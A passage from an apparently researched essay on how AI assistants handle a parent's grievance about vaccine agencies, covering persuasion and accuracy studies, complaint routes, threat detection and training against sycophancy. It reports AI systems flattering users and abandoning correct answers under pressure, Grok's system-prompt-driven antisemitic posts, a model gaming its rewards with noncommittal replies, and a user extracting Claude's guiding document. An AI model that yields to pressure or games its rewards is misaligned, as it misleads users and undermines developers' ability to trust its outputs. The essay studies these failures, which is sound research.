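More trust is not always an improvement either. About a month after the Kirk experiment, people who had talked with the AI about their theory scored 3 points lower on a general measure of conspiracy belief. That measure covered the idea that governments conceal their role in harming their own citizens, as the US Public Health Service did for decades at Tuskegee. Someone who comes to reject that idea entirely is more trusting without being better informed.

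### Chatbots and the decision to vaccinate

Changing people's beliefs about vaccines doesn't necessarily lead them to get vaccinated. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV. Some talked with a chatbot for three minutes, some read official public health material, and some received nothing.

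The chatbots raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points out of 100 compared with receiving nothing. They did no better than the official material, and a version that wrote short, conversational replies did significantly worse. The chatbots' effect had faded by the 15-day follow-up, while the official material's effect was still present after 45 days.

Conspiracy believers may have unusual reasons for their beliefs that no leaflet could anticipate, which could explain why a chatbot would beat a list of facts about an assassination but not a leaflet about HPV. Rabb and colleagues found that 60% of the claims believers gave to support the antisemitic "Great Replacement" theory were each made by only one participant. Hesitant parents, by contrast, may share a few worries about whether the vaccine is safe and necessary, and health departments have had years to write good answers.

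Older chatbots had mixed effects. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance in Thailand, Hong Kong, and Singapore* (Lee, Dabak and colleagues, 2023) reports trials with 2,045 people, including parents and guardians of unvaccinated children. In Thailand, guardians who used a chatbot were less likely to lose confidence in the vaccine's effectiveness than those who did not. But in Hong Kong, 26% of guardians who used one became less willing to vaccinate, compared with 12% of those who did not. In Singapore, chatbot users were more likely to lose confidence in the vaccine's safety.

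An assistant can therefore offer the parent a good leaflet as well as a conversation. It has to read the leaflet first, because an official page may now contain the false claim the assistant is trying to correct.

### Being open about drawbacks and mistakes

Public health officials sometimes fear that admitting a vaccine's drawbacks will put people off. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*. Some participants read frank statements about a vaccine's good or bad features, while others read vague reassurance. Frankness about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine, but it left them with more trust in the health authorities than vague reassurance did. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take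 the vaccine, and it increased belief in conspiracy theories.

In an epidemic, the fall in willingness could mean more deaths. But people who become less willing aren't necessarily making an error, because a true drawback is a reason to hesitate. The experiments measured reactions to one message from a health authority, whereas an assistant can answer follow-up questions and put a drawback in proportion straight away. This might make the fall in willingness smaller, but the experiments didn't test that.

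The same choice arises when a user asks about an agency's mistakes. Suppose the parent asks, "Has the CDC ever got a vaccine wrong?" An assistant could reply:

> Yes. In the late 1990s it recommended a rotavirus vaccine called RotaShield, which turned out to cause a dangerous bowel blockage in roughly one baby in 10,000. Reports of reactions, like the one you made, helped reveal the problem, and the CDC withdrew its recommendation in 1999. The measles vaccine has been in use far longer. It has risks too, such as seizures from fever, but they are rare and well understood, and I'd still recommend it.

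This reply admits a serious failure without inviting the parent to doubt everything. It names the vaccine, gives the size of the risk and explains how the fault came to light. It also gives the parent a good reason to follow up the son's report. Saying "Agencies make mistakes all the time" would be vaguer and more damaging, because the parent couldn't tell which advice to doubt.

Avoiding the question would be even worse, because the parent can find out about RotaShield with a single search and would then have reason to distrust the assistant as well as the CDC.

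### How accurate are the assistants themselves?

An assistant can only improve discernment if its own answers are right. In February 2025, researchers asked each of five chatbots 50 health questions, and experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The audit appeared in BMJ Open, and these figures come from *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a news report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

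That figure may exaggerate the problem, as the researchers acknowledged, because they designed their questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, which is a concern because people with grievances rarely ask multiple-choice questions.

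A test from the same month had much better results. In *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (Laily, 2026), researchers asked four chatbots about the HPV vaccine, using questions adapted partly from a scale of conspiracy beliefs. One item on that scale accuses the government of covering up a link between vaccines and autism. The researchers found no invented information or wrong numbers. However, they collected only eight conversations, and the answers were typically at a tenth-grade reading level or above, which is too hard for many readers and exceeds the researchers' eighth-grade target.

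Newer models seem better, although nobody has repeated the BMJ Open audit on them in a directly comparable way. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave correct advice on most revised guidelines, but it had been given the new evidence. Safeguards against deliberate misuse still vary between platforms. *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested six platforms in November 2025 by asking them to write health disinformation. ChatGPT and Claude never did so, while the other four often did when the request involved role-play or fiction.

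### Do people who ask AI believe more vaccine myths?

The KFF poll mentioned at the beginning linked weekly use of AI or social media for health information with belief in vaccine myths. The same pattern could appear even if chatbots had never changed anyone's mind.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults believe a vaccine myth, and that 40% of believers consult AI every week, compared with 20% of everyone else. The weekly users would then include 80 believers and 160 others, so a third of them would believe the myth. Among the remaining 760 adults, only 120 would believe it, or about 16%. Weekly users would be about twice as likely as other adults to believe the myth, purely because believers were more likely to consult AI.

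Other differences between the groups could have the same effect. People without a regular doctor might use chatbots more and also have nobody to correct a rumour. The poll's link also covers social media, where vaccine myths circulate widely, and some people use both social media and chatbots.

The poll also doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. In the experiments where AI reduced false beliefs, researchers had instructed the models to correct them. An ordinary assistant that tends to agree with its users could well increase false beliefs. To find out, researchers could survey the same people repeatedly and check whether belief in myths rises after they start using AI. Better still, they could randomly assign people to use an ordinary assistant for their health questions for several months, then test them on both true and false claims.

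## Helping the user pursue the complaint

Accurate facts about measles don't address the parent's unanswered report. Someone was told that the son had reacted to a vaccine and never called back, and the parent still doesn't know why. An assistant can't find out the reason itself, but it can help the parent ask someone who can.

### Why practical help belongs in the reply

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether they thought officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted. Tyler calls this fairness procedural justice. It includes a chance to tell one's side, respectful treatment and a neutral decision-maker who gives reasons. A parent who learns what staff did with the report,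 and why, may find a disappointing answer easier to accept than no answer.

But people can also feel better about a process that ignores what they say. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) gave students a work target and let some of them comment only after telling them it was final. Those students still rated the process as fairer than students who had no say. A chatbot that only listens could have the same effect, and the parent may feel better even though nobody at the health department will read the conversation. Helping with the complaint gets the parent's account to someone who can act on it.

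Pursuing a complaint takes work, which Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan call administrative burden in their 2018 book of that name. People face learning costs (finding out which office is responsible), compliance costs (forms and documents) and psychological costs (repeating a frightening story to several strangers). In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) match each cost to something AI can do, such as explaining rules, drafting letters or keeping track of a case. They also note that some governments tolerate or even deliberately maintain these burdens because doing so reduces demand. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a service works well.

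### Where a complaint can go

| Route | What it can achieve | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | An explanation, an apology or a quick correction | The body judges itself |
| Appeal | A new decision on a benefit, tax bill or similar ruling | Deadlines are short, and it covers only that decision |
| Ombudsman | An independent finding and a recommended remedy | Usually comes after an internal complaint; the US has no general federal ombudsman |
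| Inspector general, a watchdog inside a US agency | An investigation of fraud, waste or misconduct | Chooses its own cases and rarely settles an individual's |
| Freedom of information request | Existing records, such as emails or call logs | Brings no remedy, and agencies can withhold some records |
| Elected representative | An inquiry to the agency, or pressure to change a rule | Cannot order a different decision |
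| Court | A binding order, and sometimes money | Expensive and slow, and needs a legal claim |

An assistant should ask about deadlines first, because an internal complaint usually doesn't extend the time for an appeal. An American who disputes a Social Security decision generally has 60 days to appeal, and an exchange of letters with the local office can easily take that long.

Ombudsmen investigate few of the cases brought to them, but they find fault in most of those they do investigate. Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) upheld 75% at least in part in 2024–25, according to its *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025). That year its contact centre took over 123,000 enquiries, and it accepted 9,692 complaints. The average wait for an assessment was 67 days. Institutions tend to act when an ombudsman finds fault. English local authorities act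 on 99.9% of formal recommendations, though sometimes late, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?*.

The parent's three grievances need different treatment. Nobody can remedy the 2020 mask advice now. An objection to the CDC's autism page could go to a member of Congress. A complaint about the unreturned call should go to whichever office took the report, and it will probably be more effective if the letter leaves out the other two subjects.

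### What happens to a vaccine injury report

Parents, clinicians and manufacturers can report a reaction to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration run together. Under its long-standing procedure, anyone who files a report receives an identification number. Staff seek medical records for serious reports, including any reaction that put someone in hospital, but don't normally call about a mild fever. They look for patterns, such as the bowel blockages after RotaShield, which other studies can then test. They don't rule on whether a vaccine caused a particular person's illness.

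Hearing nothing back after a mild reaction may therefore be normal, but a lack of follow-up after a hospital stay deserves an explanation. In a 2023 BMJ investigation by Jennifer Block, doctors and patients who had filed serious reports said that follow-up had been poor or absent. If the parent told only the clinic, VAERS may never have received a report, but the parent can still file one.

Filing a VAERS report does not start a claim for compensation. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program covers MMR and most other routine childhood vaccines. A family generally has three years from the first symptom to file a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims. The injury must usually have lasted more than six months, or have required both a hospital stay and surgery, so a boy who had one seizure and recovered would not qualify.

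KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) explains what happens next. Health department staff review the petition, and one of eight special masters, who act much like judges, decides it. The family doesn't have to show that anyone was negligent. If the injury is listed in an official table and began within the period given there, the special master usually presumes that the vaccine caused it. For MMR, the table includes a severe allergic reaction within four hours. For an injury that doesn't match the table, the family has to prove the cause with medical records or expert opinion. The programme typically pays the family's legal fees even if they lose, and they can appeal.

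By September 2025 the US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program had decided 25,026 petitions and found 48% of them compensable. The share was 77% over the last ten years, partly because officials added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to the Vaccine Injury Table in 2017. A parent who hears that the programme has paid out $4.89 billion might take this as proof of a hidden epidemic of vaccine injuries. The assistant should add that there were 1.89 compensable petitions for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024.

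COVID-19 vaccines come under a separate, much less generous scheme, in which health department staff decide claims without a judge and claimants' legal fees are not covered. By March 2026 staff had decided 6,827 COVID-19 vaccine claims and found 95 (1.4%) eligible. A bill dated July 2026, the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act, would open the main programme to these claims. Kennedy also wants to expand that programme, but Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy Moves* reports that many changes would need Congress to act.

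### Turning an angry account into a complaint

Suppose the parent now writes: "My son had a seizure and ended up in hospital, and the county clinic buried it. I want whoever did this fired."

The assistant should first ask the parent what would put things right, because where the complaint should go depends on the answer. A complaint about one missed call is unlikely to get anyone fired, and the parent may decide that they mainly want to know whether the clinic reported the seizure. The assistant then asks what happened on which date, who said what, and how the parent knows. It also asks which documents the parent has and suggests requesting any that are missing.

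"Buried it" is a claim about intent, and the parent has no evidence for it. The nurse may have forgotten, or the clinic may have filed the report without telling anyone. The parent can leave the accusation out without conceding the point, because they can still ask for an explanation that would help settle it. If the parent had an email telling staff not to file reports, they should quote it in the letter, and it might be better to send the letter to an outside investigator than to the clinic.

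With invented dates, the result might be:

> My son had his MMR vaccine at your clinic on March 2, 2026. On March 10 he had a seizure with a high fever and spent a night in hospital. I told your nurse by phone on March 12. She said she would report it and that someone would call me. Nobody has called. I left a message on April 6 and had no reply. Please tell me in writing whether the clinic reported the seizure to VAERS and, if so, send me the report number. If not, please report it now and explain what went wrong. I enclose his vaccination record, the hospital's discharge summary and my phone log.

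Public bodies now publish advice on using AI for such letters, and much of it is consistent with this approach. PHSO's *Using AI to help write your complaint* (2026) includes prompts that tell the AI to put events in order, describe their effects and add no new facts. It warns against asking for legal arguments or formal legal language. That is good advice here because federal law requires clinicians to report only certain reactions, so an AI-written claim that the clinic broke the law could easily be wrong. Stockport NHS Foundation Trust's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to help write a complaint* warns that AI may present assumptions as facts or attribute decisions to the wrong people.

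Legal arguments added by an AI assistant can keep a complaint from being investigated. *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Help Write a Complaint*, from ISCAS, a British service that handles complaints about private healthcare, describes a patient whose AI-drafted letters kept raising irrelevant legal and procedural points. The patient refused to confirm the list of issues for investigation because it left some out. The provider could not identify the main concerns, and nobody investigated the original problem.

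### Do AI-written complaints succeed?

The strongest evidence that AI helps comes from complaints about financial companies. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2015 and 2024. People who were otherwise likely to do badly were more likely to use AI, so simply comparing complaints with and without it would mislead. The paper therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects whether people use AI but should not affect the outcome in any other way. It estimated that using AI raised the chance of favourable relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Its three experiments, with 1,010 participants, showed that AI could improve a complaint's chances by presenting the same facts better.

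If presentation matters that much, some people with good complaints were losing because they wrote badly, and AI can reduce that unfairness. But it can also help unjustified complaints succeed. In the bureau's system, the company decides whether to offer relief, so relief doesn't prove that a complaint was justified. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* reports that template complaints, which are often used to remove unwanted entries from credit records, won non-monetary relief 45.8% of the time, compared with 20.6% for complaints generally.

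Many officials who read AI-written complaints are less impressed. iAfrica reports that Reana Steyn, who heads South Africa's National Financial Ombud, knew of no case where AI had improved the chance of success. According to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*, her office has received 150-page complaints and citations of court cases that don't exist, all of which staff have to check. In Britain, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to 35% of responses to its initial assessments. It found some of these responses clearer, but linked heavy use of AI to more entrenched positions. Paid representatives had sent it submissions of about 200 pages in reply to decisions six to eight pages long.

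These reports conflict with the American study less than they seem to. An ombudsman can't see how a complaint would have fared without AI, and staff are far more likely to notice invented law than to notice that a chatbot tidied up a clear two-page letter. Good presentation may also have helped more with the American companies, because they weren't judging the merits as an ombudsman does.

Complaint numbers are rising sharply, but it is unclear how much of the rise is due to AI.

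| Body | Increase | What the body says about AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | 54% in 2025, to 3,490 complaints | Partly responsible, because AI tools suggest the office to people |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | 45% in 2025, to 16,160 cases | Adds to the volume and complexity of documents |
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, England | 33% in 2025–26, to 27,625 complaints | Blames a gap between what residents expect and receive, and does not mention AI |

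The first two rows come from the European Ombudsman (2026) and the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog* (2026). Schmitz and colleagues found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where officials or other reputable sources attributed a surge in demand to AI. German social courts largely blamed AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025, and some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. But the researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused these surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

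An assistant can also create a grievance. The Belgian Pensions Ombudsman found that people begin to doubt the pension service when an AI tool gives them a different answer, according to European Pensions' *‘New development’ as AI use features in Belgian pension complaints*. An assistant that is unsure of a pension rule should say so before the user accuses anyone of getting it wrong.

Agencies overloaded with complaints may introduce fees, limits or in-person appointments. Schmitz and colleagues expect these measures to work, but to deter poorer and more vulnerable people most. An assistant that pads every letter adds to the load and so makes it harder for other people to complain. Assistants should keep drafts short, look up any law they cite, and tell users when a complaint has little chance of success. Agencies have less reason to object to AI itself. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI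 in complaints* (2026) tells agencies that a complainant's use of AI doesn't matter if the agency can understand the problem.

### When a grievance becomes a threat

On August 8, 2025, a man fired hundreds of rounds at the CDC's Atlanta headquarters from across the street. He killed David Rose, a police officer, and then himself. The Georgia Bureau of Investigation said the gunman had written about his discontent with COVID-19 vaccines. He had also recently spoken of suicide.

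That month, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which describes a policy under which conversations go to human reviewers when OpenAI detects a user planning to harm others. The reviewers can ban the account, and OpenAI may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The threshold for telling the police is hard to set. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous year without telling the police. It then said it would make its criteria for referral more flexible. Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to threaten people or incite violence.

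Flagging users for ordinary anger would catch many harmless people. Suppose 300,000 people a week complain to an assistant about public bodies and three of them are planning violence. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 3,000 harmless people and two or three dangerous ones. The police could visit some of the 3,000, which would seem to confirm the fears of anyone who already thinks the authorities punish complaints. Others would learn not to tell an assistant how angry they are.

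Threatening language is also an unreliable sign of danger. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil (1999) studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent figures in the United States. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or to law enforcement. A plan is more worrying than furious language, particularly if the user names a target, a time or a weapon, or writes as if they don't expect to survive.

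If the parent writes "somebody at that clinic should pay for this", the assistant can treat this as a demand for accountability and carry on with the letter. But if the parent writes "I know what time that nurse leaves work", the assistant should stop drafting and ask directly whether they are thinking of hurting her. If the parent says yes or describes a plan, the assistant should refuse any help that could further the plan, urge them to move away from any weapon, and direct them to emergency or crisis services. If the parent convincingly explains that they were only furious, the assistant can return to the complaint. It should still keep anything that sounds like a threat out of the letter, because the clinic might call the police instead of looking for the report.

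## Training an assistant to trust institutions as far as they deserve

How a developer trains an assistant largely determines whether it drafts the parent a fair letter or an inflammatory one. Several developers now publish documents describing the behaviour they are aiming for, and these documents differ in their positions on authority.

### What developers have written down

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, and acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully match it. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", whereas tone may adapt to hints from the user. So the parent's anger may make a reply gentler, but it isn't supposed to change what the assistant says about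 measles. To avoid sycophancy, OpenAI wants the assistant to act as a "firm sounding board", a phrase quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company revised the Spec in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in the parent's closing question.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to serve people across political divides, to give balanced information where a question is truly contested, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, adding that "none of this licenses false balance". It also says that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts. In an earlier version, it more specifically asked Claude to match its confidence to the evidence even where this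 put it at odds with "official scientific or government bodies". A user extracted that version from Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and Anthropic confirmed that it was based on a real document.

The company xAI went further with its assistant, Grok. In May 2025 it published the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before any user's message) for the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X. The prompt described Grok as extremely sceptical and included an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In early July the company added instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. The company deleted the line about political incorrectness and blamed the episode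 mainly on old instructions that an update had brought back, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

Grok's instruction not to defer blindly is reasonable, but it mentions only one kind of source to doubt and doesn't help the assistant decide when that source is right. An assistant that starts out sceptical of agencies has prejudged the parent's case just as much as one that starts out loyal to them. Anthropic's earlier wording avoids this by making the evidence the reason to disagree with an official body.

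President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, requires the models the US government buys to be truthful when users want facts, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma. Vendors can meet part of the requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and a vendor that breaks the contract terms may have to pay the cost of shutting its system down. Most of these principles would suit any assistant, but a federal agency judges whether the vendor has complied, and that agency may be the institution under discussion. For example, a model sold to the CDC would contradict its customer if it told the truth about the agency's autism page.

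Written rules affect behaviour only once they enter training. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible replies, then trains later models on the results. Claude therefore applies a vague phrase about balance in thousands of judgements about which reply is better, and few people will read most of them.

### How a slight preference for agreement grows

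Preference training can work against these rules even if raters only slightly prefer to hear that they are right. A reward model usually assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters compare two equally good replies, one of which endorses an accusation, and pick the endorsing one 55% of the time. The reward model then learns a score difference of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. During reinforcement learning, the developer pushes the model towards high scores, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. If training runs to its optimum,

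new odds of endorsing = old odds × e^(score difference / β)

A model that began by endorsing the accusation 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9) would end up endorsing it about 45% of the time with β = 0.1, and about 86% of the time with β = 0.05. The training would turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour, even though no rater wanted a model that nearly always agrees. A model that never endorsed the accusation before training would still never endorse it, because the formula multiplies the starting odds, which are zero.

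OpenAI's April 2025 update is the best-documented case of a reward going wrong in this direction. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually. OpenAI went ahead despite some testers' doubts and finished releasing the update on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was plain. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It has since said that it will hold back a release for this kind of behaviour even when the metrics look good, and that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Memory matters for grievances because an assistant can use last month's complaint to infer which answer the user would like.

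### Is preference training really to blame?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against the usual explanation of sycophancy, that raters reward flattery and models learn it. The study tested three small open models whose developers had released a saved copy from each stage of training. It measured whether the models dropped correct answers under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, or flattered the user's self-image. After learning from examples of good replies, but before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. If this holds more widely, developers' choice of example replies matters more than the public's taste for flattery.

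Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked the model factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. In Yang and colleagues' test of the same behaviour, the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

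The tests probably explain much of the difference. Yang and colleagues' simulated users objected up to four times, finally with citations, and a model that already gives in to most of these objections has less room to get worse. The two groups also agree that preference training slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy in a second model, Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues attribute the contrast between OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 to which models wrote the preferred replies. For much of OLMo 3's data, a large model wrote every preferred reply and a tiny one wrote every rejected reply, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in. Tülu 3's pairs came from a mixed pool of models. When the researchers rebuilt Tülu 3's data by pairing a large model with a tiny one in the same way, its sycophancy more than doubled. Preference training can thus create sycophancy or reduce it, depending on how the preferred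 replies differ from the rejected ones.

Some deference arises even earlier in training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) put a claim such as "the answer is B" before multiple-choice questions and varied its stated source. Models that had only learned to predict text already gave more weight to a professor than to someone described as usually wrong. So a developer starts with a model that has already learned a ranking of sources from its training text. That ranking reflects how people write about professors and agencies, which may lag well behind how a particular agency behaves now.

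Yao and colleagues also separate how far a claim moves a model from how strongly the model favored its answer beforehand. Suppose one model gives the right answer 18 times the probability of the wrong one, and another gives it twice the probability. If a user's claim divides both ratios by 10, the first model keeps its answer and the second changes it, though the claim affected both equally. A developer who counted only changed answers would call the first model independent. But its answers would change on harder questions, where it starts out less certain, such as why nobody returned a call.

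Models trained only to predict text mostly kept their answers when a user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." After further training, every model gave way more often, even on answers held with the same confidence. When the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained models gave up confident answers nearly as readily as doubtful ones. If the parent insisted on a specific alternative, an assistant like that would abandon what it knows about measles about as easily as a guess about the clinic.

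Average scores can also hide which accusations a model yields to. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 saved copies of 30 models and found that yielding usually began before the later training stages, which then increased or reduced it. But those stages largely determined which questions a model yielded on. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, using the copy saved just before the final stage to identify the most vulnerable questions gave 90% precision, while using a different model built from the same base gave 50%. A company that tests one assistant on complaints about tax offices therefore can't assume that another assistant built from the same base will yield on the same complaints.

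### Does training for warmth cost accuracy?

Developers may want to train assistants to be warm because grieving or angry people deserve a kind reply, but this training can make assistants less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content, then trained the models on the result. Error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 5.4 on a test of conspiracy theories and other disinformation. When users added a false belief, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly did not fall, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the increase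 in errors.

Sadness widened the gap between warm and ordinary models to 11.9 points, but anger did not change it significantly. This does not necessarily contradict the finding by Li and colleagues that angry users hear less criticism, because the two studies measured different things. An angry message can soften the replies of both kinds of model, which would leave the gap between them unchanged.

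*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes that warmth is the main cause of the lost accuracy. It attributes most of the loss to training on casual chat that looked nothing like the tests. Three small models lost about as much accuracy, or more, when trained on similar conversations with the original replies as when trained on warm rewrites. One model's score on a truthfulness test fell by 9 points in both cases.

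But Ibrahim and colleagues had run their own control, training three of their models on versions of the replies rewritten to be cold, and found little or no loss of accuracy. Both groups are probably partly right. The unaltered conversations came from early versions of ChatGPT, and imitating a weaker model could hurt a newer one regardless of tone. Warmth seems to have done some harm in the larger models that Ibrahim and colleagues used, which Shi and colleagues did not test.

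Shi and colleagues also matched the tone to the task, using firm replies for users who sought agreement and warm ones for users in distress. This preserved accuracy much better. It raised one model's rate of resisting sycophancy from 3.7% to 9.6%, a large relative gain, but the model still agreed with users nine times out of ten. The method also falls short for a message like the parent's, because it assigns one tone to each source of examples, and the parent needs sympathy about the son and firmness about "everything" in the same reply.

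### Pairs of messages that differ in one respect

A developer can target the problem more directly with pairs of prompts that are identical except for one feature.

| What differs between the two prompts | What the assistant's judgement of the accusation should do |
|---|---|
| The user is furious in one and calm in the other | Stay the same |
| The user supports the governing party in one and opposes it in the other | Stay the same |
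| The accused body is a tax office in one and a water company in the other, with the same record and evidence | Stay the same |
| One includes an email telling staff not to file reports | Change |

Without the last row, a model could pass by giving every complainant the same answer. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) built both requirements into their training. For each question they wrote two passages of evidence that supported opposite answers, then added a user who asserted one of the answers with increasing authority. They rewarded the model for giving the answer that the evidence supported, however hard the user pushed. This reduced sycophancy across five models, and on an outside test the models became up to 17 points less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The outside test is the most persuasive evidence because the training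 had not included its kind of pressure, whereas the researchers' own measures relied on the same software that had set the rewards.

In their scheme, a user who explains how a drug moves through the body is supplying evidence, and one who says "as a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure. Grievances are harder to sort because they can mix the two. "I'm furious" is pressure, but "I phoned on March 12 and nobody called back" is testimony, which counts as some evidence even though the assistant can't check it. A developer who treated everything a complainant says as pressure would train an assistant to dismiss such testimony, as the Post Office's helpline did.

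Swapping institutions also needs care, because an institution's name carries information about its record. An assistant should doubt a body that has misled the public more than one with a clean record. The pair should therefore state both institutions' records and make them equal. Otherwise the training would teach the assistant to ignore real differences in trustworthiness.

Consistency training uses similar pairs but doesn't require anyone to write the right answer. The model answers a plain question, and the developer then trains it to give the same answer when the user adds an opinion. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 this way on only one kind of bias, a suggested answer. The training reduced that kind of biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks, and it reduced other kinds, not covered in training,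 by an average of 37%. Researchers at Google DeepMind later reported in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) that the method also reduced sycophancy in Gemini models.

Consistency training removes the influence of the user's mood on a model's answers, but it doesn't change the model's assessment of the institution. If a model's answer to a neutrally worded question in 2017 was that a Robodebt notice was probably correct, the training would have taught it to give that answer to everyone, including people whose payslips proved otherwise.

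### Separate scores for sympathy and accuracy

When a reply gets a single score for overall quality, strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a developer scores acknowledgement and accuracy from 0 to 1 and adds them. A reply that fully acknowledges the grievance but is mostly wrong (1.0 + 0.3) beats one that is fairly good at both (0.5 + 0.7). If acknowledgement counts only when accuracy reaches 0.6, the first reply scores 0.3 and the second scores 1.2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rule of grading a reply by its worst failure has much the same effect.

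There is more evidence that the single score fails than that this remedy works. In a preliminary experiment with one small model, Shi and colleagues rewarded empathy along with length and general quality. Empathy rose, while factual recall and honesty fell. *FIGS* (2026) found that a prompt stressing accuracy makes replies fail more often at acknowledgement. None of these studies trained a model on separate scores for accuracy and acknowledgement. Mohsin and colleagues did use five separate rewards, but none concerned sympathy. The rewards were for resisting pressure, following the evidence, taking a position, avoiding generic agreement and being factually correct, and removing any one of them weakened a different part of the behaviour.

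Their model also learned to exploit the rewards early in development by giving short, noncommittal replies, which none of the rewards penalised much. The researchers responded by training it on good example replies and penalising it more for drifting from them. They also penalised hedging. That is sensible in disputes about physics, but it could discourage honest replies to grievances, because "I don't know why nobody called" is a hedge and also the only honest answer. A developer would need to penalise hedging only where the evidence settles the matter.

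### Paying the model to state the true odds

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. After each reply, they could ask the model for the probability that the user's accusation is true, and score that number once the facts come out. If they use a proper scoring rule, the model gets the best score on average by reporting its actual estimate.

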